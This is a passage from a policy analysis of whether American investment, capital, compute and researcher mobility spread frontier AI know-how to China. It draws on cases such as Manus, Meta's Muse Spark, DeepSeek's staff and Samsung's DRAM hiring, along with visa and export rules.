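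Neither duty directly addresses know-how. Both concern the decision to invest, and most advice comes afterwards. The rule on directing deals makes it harder for an American to commit a foreign fund's money. But if the three other partners approve the investment, the rule doesn't obviously stop their American colleague from helping the laboratory find a finance director a year later.

The first penalty also shows that deals are much easier to police than know-how. In April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, an American company, invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi owns Plug and Play Tech Center, which runs programmes that introduce start-ups to large companies. The investment was legal, but Amidi failed to report it, which it had to do because it controlled the fund. The Treasury fined Amidi $200,000, more than twice the sum invested, according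 to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). Officials imposed the fine in July and announced it on October 7, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

Plug and Play's business is making introductions, so it is the sort of investor the Treasury had in mind when it wrote about access to networks. But the offence was failing to file a form, and if Amidi had filed, it could have made the same investment and offered Noematrix the same contacts. Under the October proposal, the investment itself would probably be illegal, because robots that run on a model count as AI systems and the sum is above $50,000.

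The fine may affect other investors more than it affects Amidi. It shows that the Treasury looks for small deals made through foreign subsidiaries, and a fund only slightly interested in a Chinese AI investment may decide that the legal work isn't worth it. Investments dropped for this reason go unrecorded, so the number of penalties is a poor measure of what the rule has stopped.

### Manus

Manus is the best-known case of American venture capital in a Chinese AI company since the rule took effect, and both governments became involved. Xiao Hong, a Chinese entrepreneur, founded the company in 2022. Its product is an agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or booking travel with little supervision. The agent relied heavily on models other companies had trained, including Anthropic's Claude. Manus had valuable skill in making models do useful work, but it was not a frontier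 laboratory in the same sense as DeepSeek.

Caixin (2026) reports that in April 2025 Benchmark, a venture capital firm in California, led a $75 million investment that valued Manus at $500 million. The outbound rule had been in force for three months, and by May the Treasury was examining the deal.

Manus moved from China to Singapore in July 2025. Rhodium writes that the Treasury struggled to justify its review after the move, and that the proposed tests of where a company does business and who directs it are probably meant to prevent a repeat. But the news report Rhodium cites for the review appeared in May, when Manus was still in China, so location can't have been the only difficulty at that point. A test based on training compute is a poor fit for a company that builds on other people's models, and the proposed ban on any AI system would address that problem more directly than a new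 definition of a Chinese company.

Manus reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within eight months. In December 2025, Meta bought it for about $2 billion, four times the valuation at which Benchmark had invested. Meta began building Manus's technology into its own chatbots, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*.

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, opened a security review of Meta's acquisition of Manus in January 2026. On April 27, it prohibited the deal in a one-line statement and ordered the companies to undo it. The statement gave no detailed reasons, but the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) linked the decision to concern about the transfer of advanced technology, and Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) mentioned criticism that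 the deal leaked technology to the United States.

Around the same time, the agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American money without its approval. Lazarus traces this to the Manus sale. American investors in these companies may now need to satisfy two governments, each of which believes such investments benefit the other side.

In the case of Manus, the clearest transfer went from China to the United States. Benchmark, an American fund, invested in the company, which Chinese engineers had built. Manus left China within three months, and Meta owned it by the end of the year. Benchmark may have given Manus useful advice, but if the Treasury had stopped the investment in April, Manus would have been more likely to stay in China and sell to a Chinese buyer. Caixin attributes the move to American pressure, so the restrictions may themselves have helped make it possible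 for Meta to buy the company, though that was not their stated purpose.

Beijing's order has the same weakness as the American rule. A government can cancel a purchase of shares, although Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, found it unclear how Meta could undo this one. Meta had owned Manus for about four months when the order came. It could return the company and delete the code, but Meta's engineers would still remember what they had learned from Manus's staff about how the agent worked.

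## Can money alone bring a laboratory to the frontier?

When American investors withdrew, Chinese laboratories still had to raise billions of dollars, and they found the money elsewhere. Money matters because a laboratory with enough of it can buy chips, pay for failed experiments and hire people who have trained large models before.

### What frontier work costs

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The two companies rent most of their chips from large technology companies. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projected that those technology companies' capital spending on AI would reach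 nearly $700 billion this year.

Chinese companies spend much less. ByteDance reportedly planned capital spending of about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) for 2026. The nearly $16 billion that DeepSeek raised in the autumn would pay for less than five months of Anthropic's computing. Chinese companies also have less income. The six leading ones earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

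Most of the money goes on compute. Epoch AI broke down the spending of three companies in 2025, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-exchange filings for MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai):

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Zhipu, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
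| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | Counted with staff | 27% | 15% |

Money can also make up for missing judgement, because a rich laboratory without an expert to rule out bad ideas in advance can test more ideas. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

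The same estimate also shows how much know-how is worth. A competitor that learned which methods worked could skip many failed experiments and, as Epoch AI points out, might reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. A competitor following OpenAI would have saved less than $4.5 billion, because it would still have needed to produce data and run some tests of its own. But even half that amount would have been several times what MiniMax and Zhipu together spent in the periods above.

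### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers and engineers, most of whom had worked at DeepMind, Google, OpenAI or Microsoft. The company released its first model, Grok, that November. It raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion in December, and filled a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips in about four months. Within two years of its founding, xAI was at or very near the frontier. In February 2025 Grok 3 took first place on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' blind votes between pairs of answers.

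xAI has stayed close to the frontier. Musk merged it into his rocket company SpaceX in 2026, and it now operates as SpaceXAI. By early September its Grok 4.6 had tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the main index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Results on individual tasks are less even. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at legal work and electrical engineering but scored 38 per cent against 58 on long command-line tasks.

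Money clearly saved xAI time, since few start-ups could have bought 100,000 chips at once. But its founders were experienced from the start, so the effect of money can't be separated from that of know-how. It is also hard to say whether the money attracted the researchers or the researchers attracted the money. Investors were backing a team with a strong record, and the researchers were joining a founder who could buy as many chips as they needed. Half of the founding team had left by February 2026, yet Grok stayed competitive, which suggests that other staff had learned the work or that xAI could afford to replace the people it lost.

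### Meta

Meta had plenty of money and chips before and after it hired a new team, so its case separates the effects of money and know-how a little better. Its capital spending in 2024 was about $39 billion. It also had experience from training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, but most of the researchers who wrote its first Llama paper had left by early 2025. Llama 4 came out that April and disappointed developers, and Meta never released the largest planned version.

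In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for a stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). Wang had not led the training of a frontier model. Meta gained much of that experience by recruiting researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, who became chief scientist. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta replied that it made offers of that size for only a few senior jobs.

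The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, ten months after the Scale AI deal. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave it 52 points, behind only one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18. Muse Spark was weaker at multi-step office work, but Meta released three more versions in the next five months. By September, the best of them trailed only two Claude models.

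Not all of this improvement came from the new staff. Muse Spark reasoned at length before answering and Llama 4 Maverick didn't, so part of the jump came from adopting a method that OpenAI and DeepSeek had already shown to work. Meta was also adding chips throughout. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a fourteen-month overhaul that included rebuilding the company's AI systems from first principles and training the Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that a typical data centre of that size costs $38 billion up front, nearly three times what Meta paid in the Scale AI deal. Meta credits the larger base models behind Muse Wonder with better results on tasks it hadn't trained for.

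Still, Llama 4 is good evidence that a very large budget is not enough, because Meta could already outspend almost any rival when it released the model. Meta's recovery supports the case for capital in a different way, because money can spread know-how when it is used to hire experienced people. If Meta had hired 50 researchers at $100 million each, which is almost certainly more than it paid, the bill would have been $5 billion, about half of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter of 2026. For a company that can afford the chips, experienced people are relatively cheap, provided they are willing to come.

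### Does the laboratory with the most compute have the best model?

Epoch AI estimated how much compute the five leading American laboratories were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The table shows those estimates beside the scores in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

| Laboratory | Compute in December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Best score in early September 2026 |
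|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 61 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | At least 59 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 66 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 62 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 61 |

Anthropic had about a third less compute than OpenAI but a better model, and SpaceXAI matched OpenAI with about a third of its compute. The comparison is rough because the estimates for Google and Meta could be wrong by half a million chips or more, and all five laboratories added compute in 2026. OpenAI was also using about half of its chips to serve around a billion users, so its advantage in research compute was probably smaller than it appears in the table. Still, among laboratories that all have hundreds of thousands of chips, the number of chips clearly doesn't determine whose model is better.

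Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is harder to reconcile with the case for capital. It scored 60 in the same tests, although Zhipu was spending at about a sixteenth of Anthropic's rate in 2025. Some of the savings probably came from distillation, which let Chinese laboratories learn from models that others had paid to develop.

SpaceX also has spare chips and rents some of its capacity to Anthropic, which pays $1.25 billion a month according to OODA Loop's *Frontier AI Lab Dynamics*. Anthropic has the stronger models and evidently values the chips more than SpaceX does, perhaps because it has more paying customers.

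### Well-funded projects that stayed behind

Abu Dhabi's government has more money than any AI start-up. In September 2023 its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, trained on up to 4,096 chips at a time. It was among the best open-weight models of its day but fell short of GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training more than a year earlier. The institute's next models were much smaller. Despite the state's wealth, the institute trained Falcon on far fewer chips than Meta used for Llama 3 a few months later, so Falcon is weak evidence of what unlimited money could have done.

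Apple is a similar case. It held more than $100 billion in cash and securities but spent far less on AI data centres than its rivals. In July 2025 the head of its model team, Ruoming Pang, left for Meta, and six months later Apple agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini. We can't tell whether Apple would have caught up by spending more, because it chose not to.

Thinking Machines had experienced people but comparatively little money. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 with several former colleagues and raised $2 billion that July. That sum would cover less than three weeks of Anthropic's computing in 2026. In August 2026 the company ranked below Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, the top four American laboratories in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). But its first product was a service for adapting other developers'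 models, so it wasn't putting all its resources into reaching the frontier.

DeepSeek is the closest example of a laboratory succeeding without imported experience. Its parent fund, Liang Wenfeng's High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before American export controls began, and Liang staffed the laboratory largely with young graduates of Chinese universities. They took less than two years to come within months of OpenAI. But they could learn from published research, and High-Flyer had been building computing clusters for years.

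Nobody can calculate how many months a billion dollars saves, because there are so few cases and talented teams attract most of the money. Every laboratory in this group that reached the frontier had both a great deal of compute and people who either had trained large models or had time to learn. The failures also suggest that a rich owner helps only if it commits the money, and Apple and Abu Dhabi committed much less than the leaders.

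### When cash cannot buy chips

Chips are scarce even in the United States. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that the world's capacity to run models is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Epoch AI also studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first limit on the company's compute growth. An American company can still get more chips by paying more, as Anthropic did when it rented them from a competitor.

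Chinese companies also face legal limits on the chips they can buy. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with weaker versions that didn't need a licence, and the department restricted most of those a year later. The policy has loosened at times. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a stronger chip than the rules had previously allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

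These controls can leave a laboratory with more money than it can usefully spend. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. If a laboratory can get only 20,000 chips this year, an extra billion dollars may pay for better salaries or more electricity, but it won't make possible a training run that needs 50,000. Money can help a little by buying smuggled chips or larger numbers of weaker ones, though both are expensive and slow ways to build a large cluster.

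Renting computing power overseas was the main legal way round the American export controls. A Chinese company could, for example, use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any. On November 19, 2026, a Commerce Department rule began to require licences for advanced American chips in overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The first reports suggest the rule matters. People familiar with Moonshot's plans expect the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses its overseas compute entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. Better safeguards against distillation had already delayed it, and the new rule could push it into 2027.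 Asian data centres have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chips fell 7 per cent in the weeks after the end of October.

A longer gap between releases would increase the average capability lag by less than the gap itself grows. Suppose every new Moonshot model comes out six months behind the leader, and the leader improves steadily. With a release every six months, Moonshot's newest model is between six and twelve months behind, or nine on average. With one release a year, it is between six and eighteen months behind, or twelve on average. The extra six months between releases therefore add three months to the average lag. The lag would grow further if the shortage also limited the experiments Moonshot could run before training each model and so made the model weaker.

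Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap for Chinese models at up to nine months. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models at cybersecurity tasks. The two figures measure different things, but neither is evidence that the controls have shut Chinese laboratories out.

Moonshot's estimate also warrants some caution because it comes from unnamed people, describes a complete loss of overseas compute that hasn't happened yet, and concerns a company that would benefit if Washington thought the rule too harsh. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also reports that American laboratories tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time as the chip rule, so it will be difficult to tell how much of any slowdown the rule caused.

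### Has scarcity made Chinese laboratories more efficient?

Critics of the controls argue that they taught Chinese companies to do more with less. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China with slower connections between chips, and its engineers wrote their own communication software to reduce the time lost. V3 also uses only about one in 18 of its weights for each token, so a model of the same size that used all of them would need about 18 times as much compute to train on the same text. (It would probably be a better model too, so the real saving is smaller.)

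Recent models give the argument some support. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored within three points of Claude Fable 5 in tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), and it cost $0.94 a task compared with $2.75 for Claude. Zhipu says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, match models three or four times as large.

But companies with plenty of chips have become efficient too. In July GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to Fable 5 than Kimi K3 did and cost only ten cents more a task. In September Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61 at $0.55 a task, while GLM-5.3 scored 60 at $0.68. These are prices, and a company may sell below cost, but they don't suggest that cheap models require a shortage of chips. V3's compute-saving designs also mostly refined ideas that Google researchers and others had developed without a shortage. When a Chinese laboratory publishes an improvement, American laboratories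 can apply it to many more chips.

The controls have probably done more for China's chip industry. Beijing was subsidising domestic chips long before 2022, but Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's while they could get them. Since then Huawei has gained customers that had little choice. In 2025 it reported training a model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 of its own chips, with results close to DeepSeek-R1's. It also linked 384 chips into a system that had more raw computing power than Nvidia's 72-chip equivalent but used about four times as much electricity.

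Others have found it harder to switch to domestic chips. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei chips in 2025, but went back to Nvidia for training after repeated failures. Moonshot also seems unable to switch easily, since it expects to wait twice as long between models. If Huawei and its suppliers can make enough good chips, Chinese laboratories will again be able to use extra money to get more compute. The controls will then be less effective because of an industry they helped to create.

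## How much know-how moves when researchers change employer or country?

Meta recovered from Llama 4 partly by hiring researchers from its American rivals. A Chinese laboratory can try the same, because the US outbound investment rule doesn't cover hiring. Economists use the term "learning by hiring" for gaining knowledge by recruiting people who acquired it elsewhere. How much a company gains depends on how much know-how one person can bring and how much of it their new colleagues learn.

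### Following inventors through their patents

Patents name their inventors, so they can be used to track moves between employers. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2010) took 3,976 patents from the 1980s whose inventors later changed employer. They paired each with a patent of the same age and technology whose inventor had not moved, then counted how often the recruit's new employer cited each patent before and after the move.

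Companies were already citing their future recruits' patents more often than the other patents in the study, so a simple comparison after the move would have exaggerated its effect. Singh and Agrawal used the difference-in-differences method to remove this existing difference. They estimated that hiring an inventor raised a company's citations of that person's earlier patents by about 202 per cent. The journal version, *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), gives 219 per cent. The absolute change is small, from 0.014 to 0.040 citations a year for each patent, or one extra citation per patent about every 39 years.

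Almost half of the increase came from recruits citing their own earlier work. Inventors who had not collaborated with the recruit accounted for only about a third. Singh and Agrawal had expected the recruit's share to shrink as colleagues learned, but it stayed high for years. Much of the knowledge therefore remained with the person who brought it, and a company that loses the recruit may lose most of the benefit. Part of the increase may not have been caused by the move, since a company that plans to enter a field will hire experts in it and read more of its patents.

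In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Song, Almeida and Wu studied engineers who left American companies for foreign ones. The new employer was more likely to build on the old employer's knowledge if the new employer was less tied to its own past research, if the engineer's expertise was far from the new employer's, and if the engineer worked outside the new employer's main field. Moves abroad passed on knowledge about as well as moves within the United States. If AI is similar, a laboratory that already trains large models will gain more from hiring somebody who knows a method it has never tried than from hiring another expert in its usual methods.

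Knowledge can also flow back to a researcher's former employer. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* reports that chip companies that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the companies that hired them, probably because former colleagues kept talking to each other. An American laboratory that loses a researcher to a rival in Beijing may likewise learn something about that rival, provided the former colleagues can still talk.

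### How Samsung caught up in memory chips

In 1983 the South Korean company Samsung decided to make DRAM, the chips used as a computer's working memory. *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) uses interviews and earlier accounts to reconstruct what happened next. NEC, Toshiba, Texas Instruments and Intel all refused to license their designs. Micron, then an American start-up short of cash, sold Samsung a licence for its 64K chip but shared as little know-how as it could.

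Samsung got the know-how by opening a laboratory in Silicon Valley the same year and hiring experienced engineers, many of them Korean, from companies such as IBM, Intel and National Semiconductor. Korean chip companies paid some of these recruits three or four times as much as their own chief executives. The laboratory mastered the design and production process for a 64K chip in six months, though competitors had predicted that Samsung could not produce one within three years. Ten months later it had its own design for a 256K chip, which was better than the one Samsung had licensed from Micron. In 1994, eleven years after entering the business, Samsung became the first company to develop a 256-megabit chip. Chang-Gyu Hwang, who led that project, had a doctorate from MIT and had advised Intel.

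An internal document lists Samsung's 36 development team leaders in 1989. Fourteen had worked abroad, twelve of them for American companies after graduate study in the United States. Another fourteen had graduate degrees from American universities but had not worked there, and eight had neither studied nor worked abroad. The proportion with foreign experience later fell as people trained in Korea took over.

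Hiring was only one reason for Samsung's speed. The company spent 12.6 per cent of its sales on research in 1987, and makers of chip equipment gave it full technical support because it was the first to buy their newest machines. Song and colleagues also ran a statistical test, but on only 28 engineers who had moved from the United States to Korea or Taiwan. The engineers' 82 later patents cited their former employers more often than chance would predict. The patents did not cite other organisations in the engineers' old region significantly more often than chance, which suggests that the engineers carried their former employer's methods more than general Silicon Valley knowledge.

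Two details of the case matter for policy. Some of the engineers did not want to live in Korea, so Samsung brought the job to California and sent Korean staff there to learn. Many of the recruits had come to the United States as students after a 1965 law made it easier for skilled people to immigrate. Most stayed because Korea had no work for them, but a majority of those whom Korean companies approached in the 1980s went home. A researcher's decision to stay in America can change once there is a good laboratory to return to.

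### Does it matter which companies a firm hires from?

Studies of AI staff usually count how many there are. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, asked whether it also matters where the staff come from. They used a database of about 535 million employment records to map moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022, separately for the United States, Europe and South-East Asia. They identified AI workers by searching job titles and descriptions for 213 terms.

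Each company received a score based on PageRank, a method that Google's founders invented for ranking web pages:

score of *i* = 0.15 ÷ *N* + 0.85 × the sum, over every other company *j*, of (score of *j* × share of *j*'s departing AI staff who join *i*)

where *N* is the number of companies. A company scores highly if it hires from companies that score highly themselves. If 100 AI workers leave Google for other companies on the map and 20 of them join the same bank, the bank receives 17 per cent of Google's score (0.85 × 20 per cent).

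Li and colleagues found that a rise of one standard deviation in this score went with an enterprise value about 2.3 per cent higher the following year, after allowing for the number of AI and other employees, assets and cash. Enterprise value is the value of a company's shares plus its debts, minus its cash. They also compared companies that rose sharply in the network with similar ones that did not. Those that rose were worth about 10 per cent more over the next few years, though the margin of error runs from about 1 to 21 per cent. The link with operating profit was weaker and could be due to chance.

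Where a company's recruits previously worked therefore gives information about its prospects that the size of its workforce doesn't. This could be because recruits from leading companies bring better methods, but good prospects also attract good recruits, and investors may take many hires from Google as a favourable sign. Li and colleagues did not measure knowledge, and their data exclude private laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, Chinese companies, and every move between regions.

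The top tenth of companies hired 73 per cent of the AI workers who moved in 2022, up from 56 per cent in 2010. But about 27 per cent of the American companies most central to the network of AI workers' moves lost that position each year, compared with fewer than 10 per cent in the network of other workers. A company outside the leading group can evidently still join it by hiring.

### Where top AI researchers work

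Carnegie China, a research centre, published a count in September 2026 in which more top AI researchers worked in China than in the United States. The 2019 figures below come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), and the exact later figures come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

| Share of top AI researchers working in | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
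|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11% | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 59% | 46.4% | 34.2% |

"Top" here means having a paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* traced about 40 per cent of these authors. It used careers they had reported themselves on the conference's submission website, according to Stan (2026) in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. The count treats the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin.

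By this measure, 57 per cent of the researchers came from China and 13 per cent from the United States. The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China rose from 57 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025. In 2025 there were 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022.

Such counts are a poor measure of who can train a frontier model. An author of one paper on medical images counts as much as the person who designed a laboratory's main training run. Leading American companies publish less than they used to, so many of their best engineers have no recent conference paper and are not counted. A narrower definition can also change the results. MacroPolo, the think tank that began the series, separately counted researchers whose papers were among the roughly 2 per cent that earned a spoken presentation in 2022.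 It found 57 per cent of them in the United States and 12 per cent in China.

The comparison over time is uncertain too. Earlier editions used a small random sample, while the latest covers more than 10,000 people whose careers the researchers could trace, and those people may differ from the rest. Sheehan and Zhuang put the 2022 shares at 42 per cent for the United States and 28 per cent for China, and their US figure differs from Carnegie's own by several points. But the rise in China's share is much larger than these discrepancies. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites a separate count by *The Economist*, in which the share of NeurIPS presenters who began their careers in China rose from 29 per cent in 2019 to half in 2025.

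American laboratories still depend heavily on people from China. 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a *Washington Post* article, mentions a leaked list of the first members of Meta's new laboratory, half of them from China. It also cites an *Economist* analysis that found that 15 per cent of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university.

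### Where DeepSeek's staff came from

DeepSeek offers a more direct test of whether people have to move for know-how to spread. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to trace the people listed as authors on the company's first five papers. Their update, which the Hoover Institution and Stanford University published in June 2026, adds two papers.

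| | First five papers | All seven papers |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Most of the American connections were brief. Of the 49 people in the first study, 31 had spent one year in the United States and nine had spent five years or more. In the update, 70 per cent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China.

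These figures are less reliable than they look, because OpenAlex probably confuses people who share a name. The American institutions in the first study include Pfizer, the biotechnology company Amgen and Boston Children's Hospital, all unlikely past employers of DeepSeek's staff. The study also lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and built his career in China.

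The original study and its update both identify a core team of 31 people at DeepSeek who signed every paper. They must be the same 31, since anyone who signed all seven papers in the update also signed the first five. Yet 14 of them had no affiliation outside China in the original study, and only ten did in the update. It is unlikely that at least four of them took up posts abroad within a year, so the catalogue's records have probably changed.

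These errors mostly add foreign affiliations that an author never had, so the true share of authors who never left China is probably higher than 54 per cent. But some authors prepared data or worked on legal compliance and would not have needed to know how to train a model.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the 65 American institutions in the first study. The study could have missed a few of their former employees, because people at those companies often publish nothing. Still, DeepSeek seems to have matched OpenAI's early reasoning model within four months without hiring anybody who had built it. That is strong evidence against the claim that frontier know-how spreads only when the people who have it move.

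The makeup of DeepSeek's staff is weaker evidence against the claim that personal contact helps. The sapphire physicists Collins studied needed only one visitor from Moscow, so a small minority of DeepSeek's staff could have brought useful habits from American universities. Engineers can also learn from foreigners without leaving home. Microsoft has run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998, where Kaiming He and three colleagues wrote the 2015 paper on ResNet, a way of training very deep networks that most large models still use. A list of researchers' addresses would show such people as never having left China.

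### Researchers who returned

Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers who worked in the United States in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere. Only a few had moved to Chinese institutions, but they included two company founders and two senior figures at large technology companies.

Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot in 2023. Other researchers have come directly from frontier laboratories. KrASIA reports that Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, and Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance. These two are more likely than Yang to have carried unpublished methods, because they had worked inside companies that keep their methods secret.

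Comparing Moonshot with DeepSeek, founded the same year by someone who had studied in China, gives a rough idea of how much a returnee adds. The two companies reported comparable reasoning models within days of each other, so China would have had such a model that month even if Yang had stayed in Pittsburgh. But DeepSeek had far more chips of its own, so Yang's experience may have made up for some of that difference. His absence might also have mattered more for later models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

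Nobody has measured how many months Tencent or ByteDance saved by hiring from American laboratories. Patent evidence suggests that the gain is largest when a company is starting something new, but both companies already had large AI teams.

Once a few companies in a country have the know-how, people who change jobs within that country can spread it further. Luo Fuli, a member of DeepSeek's core team, later moved to Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, to lead its model development. American visa and export rules don't affect such moves. Even a determined government finds them hard to stop. When Hyundai hired two of Samsung's leading chip engineers, Samsung's chairman complained to the president of South Korea, who had both of them sent back. But junior engineers who had worked on Samsung's most advanced chips still moved to its rivals.

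### American visas and prosecutions

Since June 2020, a presidential order has barred from the US Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the US government links to China's military. CSET estimated in 2021 that the order could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners.

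The Carnegie Endowment names the 2020 order as one likely reason why more Chinese researchers now stay in China. The other is that China's AI industry offers them better jobs, and the data don't show how much each contributed. Even if the order explains only a small part of the change, its effect on the spread of know-how may be the opposite of what Washington intended.

If the order keeps out 100 promising students who would have behaved like the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed, Chinese institutions would lose about ten people with American experience, while American institutions would lose 87 researchers, many of whom would work in China instead. The ratio may be less lopsided for ordinary students. A doctoral student in Texas told KrASIA that about 70 per cent of the AI researchers around them stay in the United States and 30 per cent go back. People from military universities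 may return even more often, in which case the order makes more sense for them than for Chinese students in general.

Prosecutions have also pushed people out. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to charges against some Chinese-born academics, though many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt the government had racially profiled them. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions reported in 2024 that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 per cent after the campaign began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better jobs in China account for some of that rise. AI researchers may have been less affected, given that 87 of Sheehan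 and Zhuang's 100 stayed.

A famous precedent is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials accused him of communist sympathies and took away his security clearance. They then kept him in the country until 1955, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. After they let him leave for China, he went on to lead its missile programme.

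### What engineers may share, and for whom they may work

American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. If a chip designer in California explains a controlled manufacturing process to a Chinese colleague without permanent residence, the employer may need a deemed-export licence. The rule can apply to know-how shared in conversation, but it covers only technologies on the government's control list and exempts published research. The list includes advanced chip manufacturing but not most of what an engineer learns by training a language model.

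There is little evidence of how much knowledge the deemed-export rule has kept from China. A Chinese engineer can learn a great deal from work that needs no licence and take that knowledge home. The effect on employers is easier to see, because they have to wait for approval before some recruits can start the work they were hired for. They may prefer a slightly weaker candidate with a green card.

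In October 2022 the US Commerce Department required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they used non-American equipment. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. The Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and the memory chip maker YMTC reportedly asked American employees in important technical jobs to leave.

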